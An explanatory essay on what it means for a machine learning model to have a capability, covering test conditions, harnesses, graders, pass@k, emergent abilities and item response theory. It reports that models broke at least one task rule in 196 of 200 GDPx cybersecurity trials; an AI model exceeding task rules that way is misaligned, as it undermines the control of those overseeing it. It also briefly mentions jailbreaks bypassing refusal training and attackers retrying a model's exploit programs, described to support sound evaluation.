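# What it means for a machine learning model to have a capability, and why capability evaluations depend on the answer

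## Capability claims and the parts of a test

In machine learning, a capability is something a model can do, such as translating a letter, writing a working program or passing a bar exam. A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which a training procedure adjusts to fit data. Most of the argument about capabilities now concerns large language models, which take in text and produce text. Nobody programs these models task by task, so their developers learn what a new one can do largely by testing it. Researchers call such tests capability evaluations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and how firms use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks. The EU's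 AI Act refers to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) in several key provisions.

All of these decisions rest on capability claims, which are statements of the form "model M can do X". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) observed that such statements were common but that hardly anyone had asked what they mean. A capability claim is about M in general, so it is like "Jian can hit a home run" rather than "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch".

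Suppose X is adding two-digit numbers. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a model is asked "What is 23 + 34?" and correctly answers 57, but its prompt began with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. They argue that the answer is no evidence that the model can add, because the model was doing something else and its output happened to match the sum. They say the same of a variant in which the model is instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 and outputs 57.

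That verdict seems right, but the record doesn't show that the model can't add, either. The evidence needed to show that depends on what "can" means. The claim may be about test results, in which case we need a better test, with many sums and no planted answer. It may be about what would happen if the model were trying to add, which the instruction gave it no occasion to do. Or it may be about a process inside the model that computes sums and could be inactive while the model copies 57. People who agree on every fact about the record can still disagree about whether the model can add.

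### From a task to a score

A tester makes several choices before a test produces a score. The first is what counts as doing X. If X is adding two-digit numbers, there are 90 such numbers and hence 8,100 ordered pairs, and a model succeeds on the pair (x, y) if it outputs x + y. Few tasks are this clearly defined, and even here the tester has to decide whether the task includes sums written in words, such as "twenty-three plus thirty-four", or sums that appear within a shopping bill. The right choice can also depend on where the model will be used. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. If it will mostly be used on reviews of romantic comedies, a test of it should contain more of those.

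One instance of the task, such as the pair (23, 34), is a query. A prompt template turns the query into text, for instance by inserting the two numbers into "What is x + y?", and the same query can go into many prompts. The tester may also add a few worked sums first (few-shot prompting) or tell the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Both raise scores on a wide range of tasks.

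A piece of software called a tokenizer then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To get from scores to an answer, the software converts them into probabilities. Where z_i is the score of token i, the usual rule is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the tester controls. Suppose that at T = 1 only two tokens have any real chance: 57, the right answer, with probability 0.6, and 67 with probability 0.4. With the same weights, a tester who always takes the most likely token gets the right answer every time, while one who samples from the probabilities gets it 60% of the time, or about 69% if T is lowered to 0.5.

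A test may also include a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools or memory, or calls it repeatedly. If the scaffold includes a calculator, the model only has to pass 23 and 34 to it correctly.

The last part of a test is the grader. A grader that looks for exactly "57" will fail a model that writes "The answer is 57." Similarly, Harding and Sharadin cite a finding by Chen and colleagues that GPT-4's apparent decline at a coding task from one update to the next came from a grader that couldn't handle a superficial change in how the model formatted its code. When there is no fixed right answer, a person or another model does the grading. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favour their own output.

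"Test conditions" here means everything around the model that affects its answer: the prompt, sampling settings, tools, and limits on time and tokens. "Elicitation" means trying to find the conditions, or further training, that bring out the model's best performance.

The model's training history also matters. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given "23 + 34 =", it may continue with 57 or with more exercises, as a worksheet would. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights. Developers use it to teach a base model to follow instructions and to decline certain requests (refusal training). A model trained to refuse sums would score zero on all 8,100 pairs. Most people would hesitate to conclude that it can't add, particularly if an oddly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") got it to answer correctly.

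### Where the model ends

In the claim "M can do X", M might be the weights or the deployed system, which in a commercial product includes input and output filters, hidden instructions placed before the user's first message, and links to outside software. Or the claim may really be about a person using the model. Harding and Sharadin point out that "inexperienced programmers can create malware using M" could be true even where "M can create malware" is false.

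Models can rank differently depending on whether a test result is meant to describe their weights alone or the whole system, including safety filters. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in which models ran, where possible, in their own makers' agent software. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 12% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis said that safety filters had lowered both scores. When the three fields where the filters were active (cybersecurity, biology and alignment) were excluded, Astra came first. This doesn't prove that Astra's weights are stronger, since Astra might be weaker in those three fields even without filters. The filtered system's score is still useful to a buyer who needs biology work done,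 but not to someone worried about stolen weights.

Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the core function that maps tokens to scores, fixed by its parameters and architecture. They count everything else, including the tokenizer, as background conditions. They apply a general rule that they call the fixed point perspective. To the extent that a feature stays the same across all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to count it as part of the model, and whatever testers vary is a condition of the test. The tokenizer is a condition because researchers sometimes swap it. Mirchandani and colleagues, for example, got significantly better results on an abstract reasoning benchmark by changing how the software split the puzzles into tokens.

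One worry is that the rule makes the identity of a model depend on the habits of its testers. A component that everyone leaves alone counts as part of the model until one laboratory replaces it, and then it stops counting, even though the model itself hasn't changed. This would probably not trouble Harding and Sharadin much, because they regard the choice of what counts as part of the model as largely a matter of convention, to be judged by its usefulness for evaluation. The rule is useful because testers can use it to decide which features a capability claim has to mention. Harding and Sharadin also suggest that a scaffold which chains many model calls together in complex ways amounts to a change of architecture, and so to a new model, but they don't say how complex it has to be.

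### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A case from September 2026 shows how much can depend on the boundary. ARC-AGI-3, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on the ratio of a human baseline's action count to the model's. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained at the launch in March that the scoring rule squares this ratio. A model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 therefore earns 1% for that level, and a model that beats the baseline gets no bonus.

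ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same semi-private set of games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a minimal interface, identical for every company's models, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses older material to make room (compaction). The two scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The effort was maximum for 62.7% and high for 99.9%, so the full set of scores makes a fairer comparison.

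| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to about 80 points. Money doesn't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter run cost less at every effort level.

OpenAI had argued for such settings two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI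 has an obvious interest in the higher score, but it also defends the settings on the grounds that it trains and deploys its models with them on.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that comparisons between companies might suffer. Testing with Duke University, which The Decoder reported in March, supports excluding harnesses built for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so much of the skill on the familiar game evidently came from what people had written into the harness.

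If the claim is about the weights, the Provider Adapter result is strong evidence that Astra can play unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. Retained reasoning and compaction contain nothing about the games, so the weights had to supply the rest. The title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help and reached only 38.3%, though on the public games and in OpenAI's own run, so the harness alone can't account for Astra's 99.9%. TNW is right that many reports, including its own by its admission, erred in comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

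The fixed point rule gives the same answer for the weights. When ARC Prize tested every model on its official leaderboard through one interface, readers could treat the interface as part of each entry. Now that the harness varies, it is a test condition, and Astra is one model with two sets of scores. The 62.7% then looks like a shortfall in performance, meaning what a tester observes on an occasion, and not in competence, the underlying capacity. Someone who uses "Astra" to mean a system with no memory beyond its own notes, which is a reasonable use of the name, will see a shortfall in competence instead. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Under its testing policy as of November 2026, the two harnesses are used to answer different questions, and each result must be labeled.

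ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and execute code. Astra built a maze solver and later a program to predict the movements of patrolling guards. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

### What a model can do and what it does

Capability is also distinct from propensity, which is how often a model does something in ordinary use. A model that can add well may still use a calculator for every sum. The GDPx tests included 200 cybersecurity trials that examined conduct, and according to Tamindir, the models broke at least one task rule in 196 of them. That count is evidence of propensity, at least under those conditions, but it doesn't establish whether the same models could have followed the rules.

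Confusing inability with unwillingness is most serious when the task is dangerous. A developer who wants to release a model may argue that it cannot help to build a weapon (an inability claim) or only that it will not. Refusals in ordinary use are evidence that it will not help, but weak evidence that it cannot. The amount of success needed to establish a capability may also vary with the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for something like hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern.

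Four competing accounts of "can" could settle such cases. On the performance account, a capability is reliable success under stated test conditions. On the latent-trait account, it is a level, inferred from results on many tasks, that explains those results and predicts new ones. On the conditional account, which Harding and Sharadin defend, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when trying to do X. On the mechanistic account, a capability is an internal process that computes the task. The model trained to refuse every sum lacks the capability on the performance account if the stated conditions leave the refusals in place, but it may still be able to add on the conditional and mechanistic accounts.

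## Capability as success under stated conditions

A developer who reports that a model got 95% of a set of sums right, and concludes that it can add, is relying on the performance account. The account fits in one line. M can do X under conditions B if

E_{q ~ Q}[ m(M, q, B) ] ≥ t

Q is a distribution of queries, which sets how often each query comes up. The metric m scores the model's answer to query q, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. E is the average score over queries, and over repeated samples if the model's answers vary. The model has the capability if this average reaches the threshold t.

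Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in their work on moving capabilities from one model to another. They average over prompts as well as queries, and they require the score to hold up when someone slightly rewords either. A model that adds correctly only when the question is phrased in one particular way might therefore not count as able to add.

### Queries, conditions, metric and threshold

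A model's score depends on the choice of queries, even for addition. Suppose a model adds each column correctly but always forgets to carry from the units. If all 8,100 two-digit pairs are equally likely, it answers 55% of them correctly, because those pairs have nothing to carry from the units. It scores zero if the tester uses only pairs that need that carry, such as 28 + 34. The name of a test can also be slightly inaccurate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, tested "3 digit addition" on numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999, so about 19% of the pairs contained at least one number with fewer than three digits.

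*A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit sums right with no worked examples in the prompt and 100% with a few. If t is 0.9, GPT-3 can add two-digit numbers with examples but not without them. On the performance account, these conclusions don't contradict each other, because a capability claim that leaves out B is incomplete.

How much credit a near miss gets depends on the metric. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) scores addition by exact match, relative error (how far off the number is) and edit similarity (how much of the string is right). If the right answer is 57, then 58 and 67 both score 0 on exact match and 0.5 on edit similarity, because each has one of the two digits right. But 58 is off by under 2% and 67 by almost 18%. That difference would matter to someone estimating a shopping bill but not to someone typing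 in a door code.

Trouble with formatting can also look like a lost ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model whose score on BBH, a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.14 after further training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, which interfered with automatic scoring. A training setting had excluded the end-of-text token from the training signal, so the model wasn't trained to stop. Restoring that signal, without changing the training data, raised the score to 66.44, higher than before the further training. On the performance account, 25.14 was a correct result because the model did fail under that metric, but reporting it as a loss of reasoning would have been a mistake.

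The account does not set a value for the threshold t, which has to be chosen to suit the model's use. The threshold applies to the true average, which a test only estimates. A model that gets 97% of sums right in the long run has about a 5% chance of getting 100 randomly chosen sums all correct, so a perfect score on 100 sums is weak support for a claim of 99% reliability.

An average success rate can also hide how successes are spread across problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of success on every problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both average 0.5, but retrying helps A a great deal and doesn't help B. To distinguish them, the paper proposes Cover@τ, the fraction of problems on which a model's chance of success is at least τ. At τ = 0.8, B covers half of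 the problems and A covers none.

### What the account is good for

The main merit of the performance account is that anyone can check a claim made under it. Two laboratories that use the same Q, B, m and t should reach the same verdict, apart from sampling error, and if they don't, they can look for the setting that differs. Neither has to judge what goes on inside the model or whether it was trying.

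Defining capability as success under stated conditions is also useful to people who can't change those conditions. Harding and Sharadin mention customer-service systems in which people choose from a fixed menu of queries and hidden software turns the choice into a prompt. The firm running such a system needs to know how often the model succeeds with that prompt, and knowing that a better prompt would work doesn't help it. Harding and Sharadin call this a deployment-specific ability. They accept that a model could have one by repeating memorised answers, as long as it never receives a new question in that setting, but in their view such success isn't evidence of a general ability.

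Harding and Sharadin nevertheless reject benchmarks as part of the definition of capability, because many capabilities have none and some probably never will. Their examples include writing beautiful poetry and organising a particular user's calendar. A defender of the performance account could reply that m doesn't have to be an answer key, since a panel of readers could score the poems. That seems fair to me as a defence of the definition. But two panels may disagree about a poem in a way that two people checking a sum won't, so the account loses some of its main merit in these cases.

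Comparing models is harder because it requires deciding whether to test them all under the same conditions B. Liang and colleagues, who built the evaluation suite HELM, gave every model the same prompts because they considered the prompt part of the user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin object that a prompt can hold back one model much more than another, so identical conditions don't test the models' capabilities equally. They would compare models by testing each under the conditions that suit it best.

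### Success under some conditions

On a wider version of the account, M can do X if there is some set of conditions B under which it reliably does X. B is no longer fixed in advance, so the tester may search for it. Harding and Sharadin call this version the orthodox analysis and think it is what most practitioners have in mind.

With this change, whether a model has a capability no longer depends on one prompt. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers all along, because it scored 100% when given a few worked examples. Its lower score without them was a failure of performance. The model trained to refuse sums can also add, if some jailbreak works reliably.

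Negative claims are much harder to support if success on any prompt counts as having the capability. One successful prompt is enough to show that a model can add, but however many prompts fail, the next one might work. If capability instead means success under specific conditions, a failed test shows that the model lacks the capability under the conditions tested.

The wider version also allows prompts that supply the answer. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function from queries to inputs. One such function takes the pair (x, y), works out the sum, and writes "Repeat this number:" followed by the sum. Under those conditions, a model that can only copy gets all 8,100 pairs right. The requirement of reliability does exclude the instruction to output 57 whatever the question, because only 38 of the pairs add up to 57 and the model would score less than 0.5%.

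An obvious fix is to require the same template for every query, with only x and y filled in. This excludes the copying prompt, but a fixed template could still contain a table of all 8,100 sums, so that the model only has to look up the right row, or full instructions for column addition. I doubt that most people would say that a model using the table can add. They would probably disagree with each other about the instructions, since children also learn to add from instructions. The orthodox analysis cannot distinguish these cases, because its only test is whether the model reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin's remedy is to count only outputs produced when the model is trying to do X, which is the conditional account.

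### Success within k attempts

Another way to be generous to a model is to give it several attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt in k succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.02) has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (k = 100).

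In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to test Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had fine-tuned on computer code. They wrote 164 programming problems and counted a program as correct if it passed automatic checks called unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. On three example problems in the paper, its chances of success on a single attempt were 90%, 17% and 0.5%. For the hardest of the three, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 39%.

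Since p is unknown, it has to be estimated. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the 200 are all failures. Putting c/n into the simpler formula in place of p gives a biased estimate. With one success in 200 and k = 100, for example, the simpler formula gives 39% and the unbiased one 50%.

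The order of averaging matters too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) computes the pass@k curve for each problem and then averages over problems. If a model has p = 0.04 on one problem and p = 0 on another, this method gives a pass@100 of 49%. Averaging p first gives 0.02 and a pass@100 of 87%, which is too high because no number of attempts will solve the second problem.

Pass@k also depends on being able to tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe it as letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. Codex-S, a further fine-tuned version, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the unit tests to pick among them. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, the figure was 44.5%. So most of the gain from extra attempts required a way to check the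 answers. Programmers often have one, but for two-digit addition the gain is no use, because anyone who can check 100 proposed sums can do the sum.

### How many attempts to allow

The account fails if k has no limit. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token with equal probability. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the right answer is one token long, p is 0.00001, and UNIFORM passes 63% of the time at k = 100,000. For any p above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows, so the account implies that UNIFORM can do anything that can be done by writing text, given enough attempts. Harding and Sharadin think UNIFORM has very few abilities, which seems right.

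Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers. It solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. By my arithmetic, someone picking at random from those 30 answers would have a 97% chance of solving any given problem within 100 attempts.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 so that the measure doesn't reward repeated guessing. That is sensible for many tasks, but no single range can suit all of them. For example, a model guessing at random among 30 possible answers would still pass 66% of the time at k = 32.

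It seems better to set the limit according to how often a guesser would pass. One could, for instance, allow the largest k at which someone who knows only the range of possible answers would pass no more than 5% of the time. With 30 possible answers, that permits one attempt. The sum of two two-digit numbers lies between 20 and 198, so there are 179 possible answers and the limit is nine attempts. For UNIFORM's one-token task, it is about 5,100. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, and a limit of this kind only guards against mistaking luck for skill. A model with p = 0.02 on two-digit sums does between three and four times as well as the guesser but is still unreliable, since it gets 98% of its attempts wrong.

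Cover@τ, the share of problems a model has at least a probability τ of solving, is more informative about reliability than pass@k. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ across all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). As k grows, almost all of the weight moves to values of τ near zero, so pass@k depends mainly on how many problems the model solves at least occasionally. On unfamiliar problems from five kinds of mathematical task, the Qwen model had at least a 20% chance of success on 14.9% of the problems, and at least an 80% chance on only 1.1%. After reinforcement learning with a method called KL-Cov, the figures were 33.6% and 23.3%. *AGPO* (2026) and other recent work still treat pass@k at large k as the limit of what a model can solve by reasoning, which has made it the main measure in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities.

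Harmful capabilities call for a different limit. Suppose a model asked to write a program that breaks into a certain server succeeds with probability 0.02. An attacker can test each program on a private copy of the server's software, so 100 attempts are easy to make, and the chance that at least one works is 87%. An evaluator who required 90% success on single attempts would report that the model can't do it, which would mislead someone deciding whether to release the model. Here k should be at least the number of attempts that an attacker could feasibly make and check. That number may be very large for software, but it will be small where each check takes weeks in a laboratory, and it may be 1 where a failed attempt gives the attacker away.

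Harding and Sharadin allow for something like this. They describe a "circumstantial" sense of "can" in which a model that has just done X obviously could do X, even if it succeeded by luck. They set this sense aside when they analyse capabilities but accept that it may matter for deciding where to deploy a model.

I don't think a very large k would make UNIFORM dangerous as well. An attacker who could generate and check enough random text to find a working program would not need a language model, since their success would come from the checking. The model in the example is worrying because it cuts the search to about 50 programs on average.

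### The dispute over emergent abilities

A well-known dispute about whether capabilities appear suddenly as models grow centred on the choice of metric. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One of their examples was an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

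*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers another explanation, that the jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all five to be right, so the expected score is p^5, while the average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p).

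| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 90% |

If p rises steadily as models grow, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. With only a few model sizes plotted, the climb looks like a sudden jump. Real models behaved much this way on addition. Quanta Magazine reported that under the new metrics, larger models got more and more digits right, with no sudden jump.

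Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, warning that exact match could make gradual progress look like emergence. On six of their tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the right answer, and found it improving in small models that still scored near zero. But they thought the choice of metric was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer right piece by piece.

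Later work gives them some support. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same data, and compared them by pre-training loss (how badly a model predicts its training text) instead of size. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues reanalysed the two exam datasets with continuous metrics, such as the probability given to the correct option. This is good evidence that some thresholds don't come from all-or-nothing scoring, although performance rose gradually after the threshold instead of jumping. One of the continuous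 metrics, the Brier score (a squared error on the predicted probabilities), also improved somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues doubt that this reflected progress on the task.

A smooth curve can also hide jumps. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous metrics remove some discontinuities, but others remain when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. Each run either acquires the ability or doesn't, so the results fall into two clusters, but the average over many runs can still rise gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing metrics and still reports abrupt changes during training. In October 2026, the textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness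 of emergent abilities as contested. I think Schaeffer and colleagues were largely right, at least for addition.

None of this makes exact match a bad metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues never said researchers should stop using such metrics. If X is giving the correct sum, getting four of five digits right is a failure, and on the performance account the small models couldn't add. On that account, a model also goes abruptly from lacking a capability to having it when its score crosses t, however smoothly the score was rising. An evaluator who wants warning of what the next model will be able to do should therefore record accuracy on individual digits as well as on whole sums, since a model that scores 3% on five-digit answers may already be getting half of the digits right.

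## Capability as a level estimated from many tasks

If a model gets 95% of a set of sums right, that average can't be used to predict which sums it is likely to get wrong. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that figure has to give the model the same 79.8% chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest. The figure is even less useful for predicting results on problems from another source. A smaller related model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that supposedly all test mathematical reasoning. On the performance account, these are four results under four sets of conditions, with no explanation of why they differ.

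The latent-trait account explains a model's chance of success on a question by the model's level of ability and the question's level of difficulty. The ability level is called "latent" because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually estimate it with item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for educational tests.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

IRT calls each question an item. In a common version, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies to AI systems, the probability of a right answer is

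P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The slope a, also known as the item's discrimination, sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes that point.

Suppose a = 1 for every item and a model has θ = 1. It succeeds 95% of the time on two-digit sums with no carrying (b = −2) and 12% of the time on some much longer sums (b = 3). Its average score is 54% on a test with equal numbers of each and 87% on a test with nine easy sums for every hard one, but θ is 1 in both cases. On this account, "M can add two-digit numbers" means that M's ability is far enough above the difficulty of those sums. For 90% reliability, θ − b must be at least ln(9)/a, or about 2.2 when a = 1.

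The tester estimates θ, a and b by running many models on many items, recording the right and wrong answers in a table, and finding the values that make the table most probable. Adding 5 to every θ and every b would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and the tester has to choose one. For multiple-choice items, the tester can add a guessing parameter c, so that P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). With four options, c is about 0.25. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) includes this parameter and treats whole video games as items and AI systems as test-takers.

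Once the items are on a common scale, testers can compare models that took different tests, which *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) counts among IRT's main attractions. IRT can also make testing much cheaper. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, they could estimate a model's full score from about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost of evaluation by 97–99%.

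*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates θ if they fail on items with different slopes. When the item parameters are known, the estimate depends on Σ a_i x_i, where x_i is 1 for a right answer to item i and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer to a steeper item therefore counts for more. If all the slopes are equal, two models with the same number of right answers get the same estimate, even if one solved the hard items and the other the easy ones.

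The formula also works for behaviour that has little to do with capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the variation between models, and one of them was how strictly a model refuses requests, which is a propensity. On a test of only sums, the model trained to refuse them would get the same very low θ as one that can't add. To tell them apart, the tester needs other evidence, such as the model's results on related tasks that it doesn't refuse.

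IRT alone doesn't solve the problem of new tasks either. An item has no estimated difficulty until some models have attempted it, so most IRT methods can't predict success on a new item, as Zhou and colleagues note. To predict this, a tester needs a way to judge how demanding a task is before any model has tried it.

### Inferring a profile by triangulation

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) start from the demands of each task. In one task, an agent in a simulated arena has to reach a reward that has gone out of sight behind one of three walls. The agent needs object permanence (understanding that hidden things still exist), memory for where the reward went, and the ability to navigate ramps and walls, so a failure on this task alone could come from lacking any of these abilities. If the agent does well on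 tasks with difficult routes and on tasks that strain its memory, it probably failed because it lacks object permanence.

To apply this reasoning to many tasks at once, the evaluator first annotates every task with the features that might make it hard. In the first experiment, these were the reward's size, its distance, whether it was to the left or right, and whether it was behind the agent. The evaluator then writes down how abilities and features combine to produce success, in a diagram with equations that Burden and colleagues call a measurement layout. For navigation, the layout subtracts the demands of distance and position from the agent's ability, allows for any bias towards left or right, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1 with a logistic function. It does the same for vision, using the reward's size. It then multiplies the two numbers, because good eyesight can't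 make up for an inability to move, and adjusts for noise. An agent with 0.9 for navigation and 0.5 for vision would have a 0.45 chance of success before the adjustment.

Next the evaluator runs the agent and records which tasks it completes. The evaluator then uses Bayesian inference to estimate the agent's ability levels from this record, starting with no strong assumption about them and giving more weight to combinations of levels that make the observed successes and failures probable. The result is a capability profile, with an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for each ability. To predict the outcome of a new task, the evaluator puts the task's features and the profile into the same equations.

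Burden and colleagues applied this to 68 agents from a competition, using 69 tasks. They estimated that an agent named Juohmaru, which completed 54% of the tasks, had a navigation ability of 2.50 on a scale up to 5.3 and a visual ability of 0.92 on a scale up to 1.9. The standard deviations were 1.08 and 0.44, so 69 tasks left a lot of uncertainty. Still, for agents with overall success rates between 20% and 70%, the ability profiles predicted success on a held-out fifth of the tasks better than the agents' average success rates did.

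Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so for the second experiment one team of researchers designed 30 artificial agents, and a second team inferred their profiles from their results without knowing the designs. The second team described the agents correctly in about 75% of cases. They failed to spot "fraudsters", which went to the place where the reward was last seen and so appeared to have object permanence. They also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks involving cups, because their layout had no feature for the type of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, and 0.13 for the 13 agents built only from features in the layout. The method can separate abilities that an evaluator has thought of, but it may assign the effects of anything else to the wrong ability.

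### Predicting success on unseen tasks

A measurement layout requires detailed knowledge of one kind of task. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by writing 18 general rubrics, each rating one kind of demand in a question. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate measure covers how hard the answer is to guess. The levels run from 0 to 5+. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, so one in 100 can answer a question at level 3.

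GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, though all five co-wrote the study. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each rubric, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability on that rubric is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

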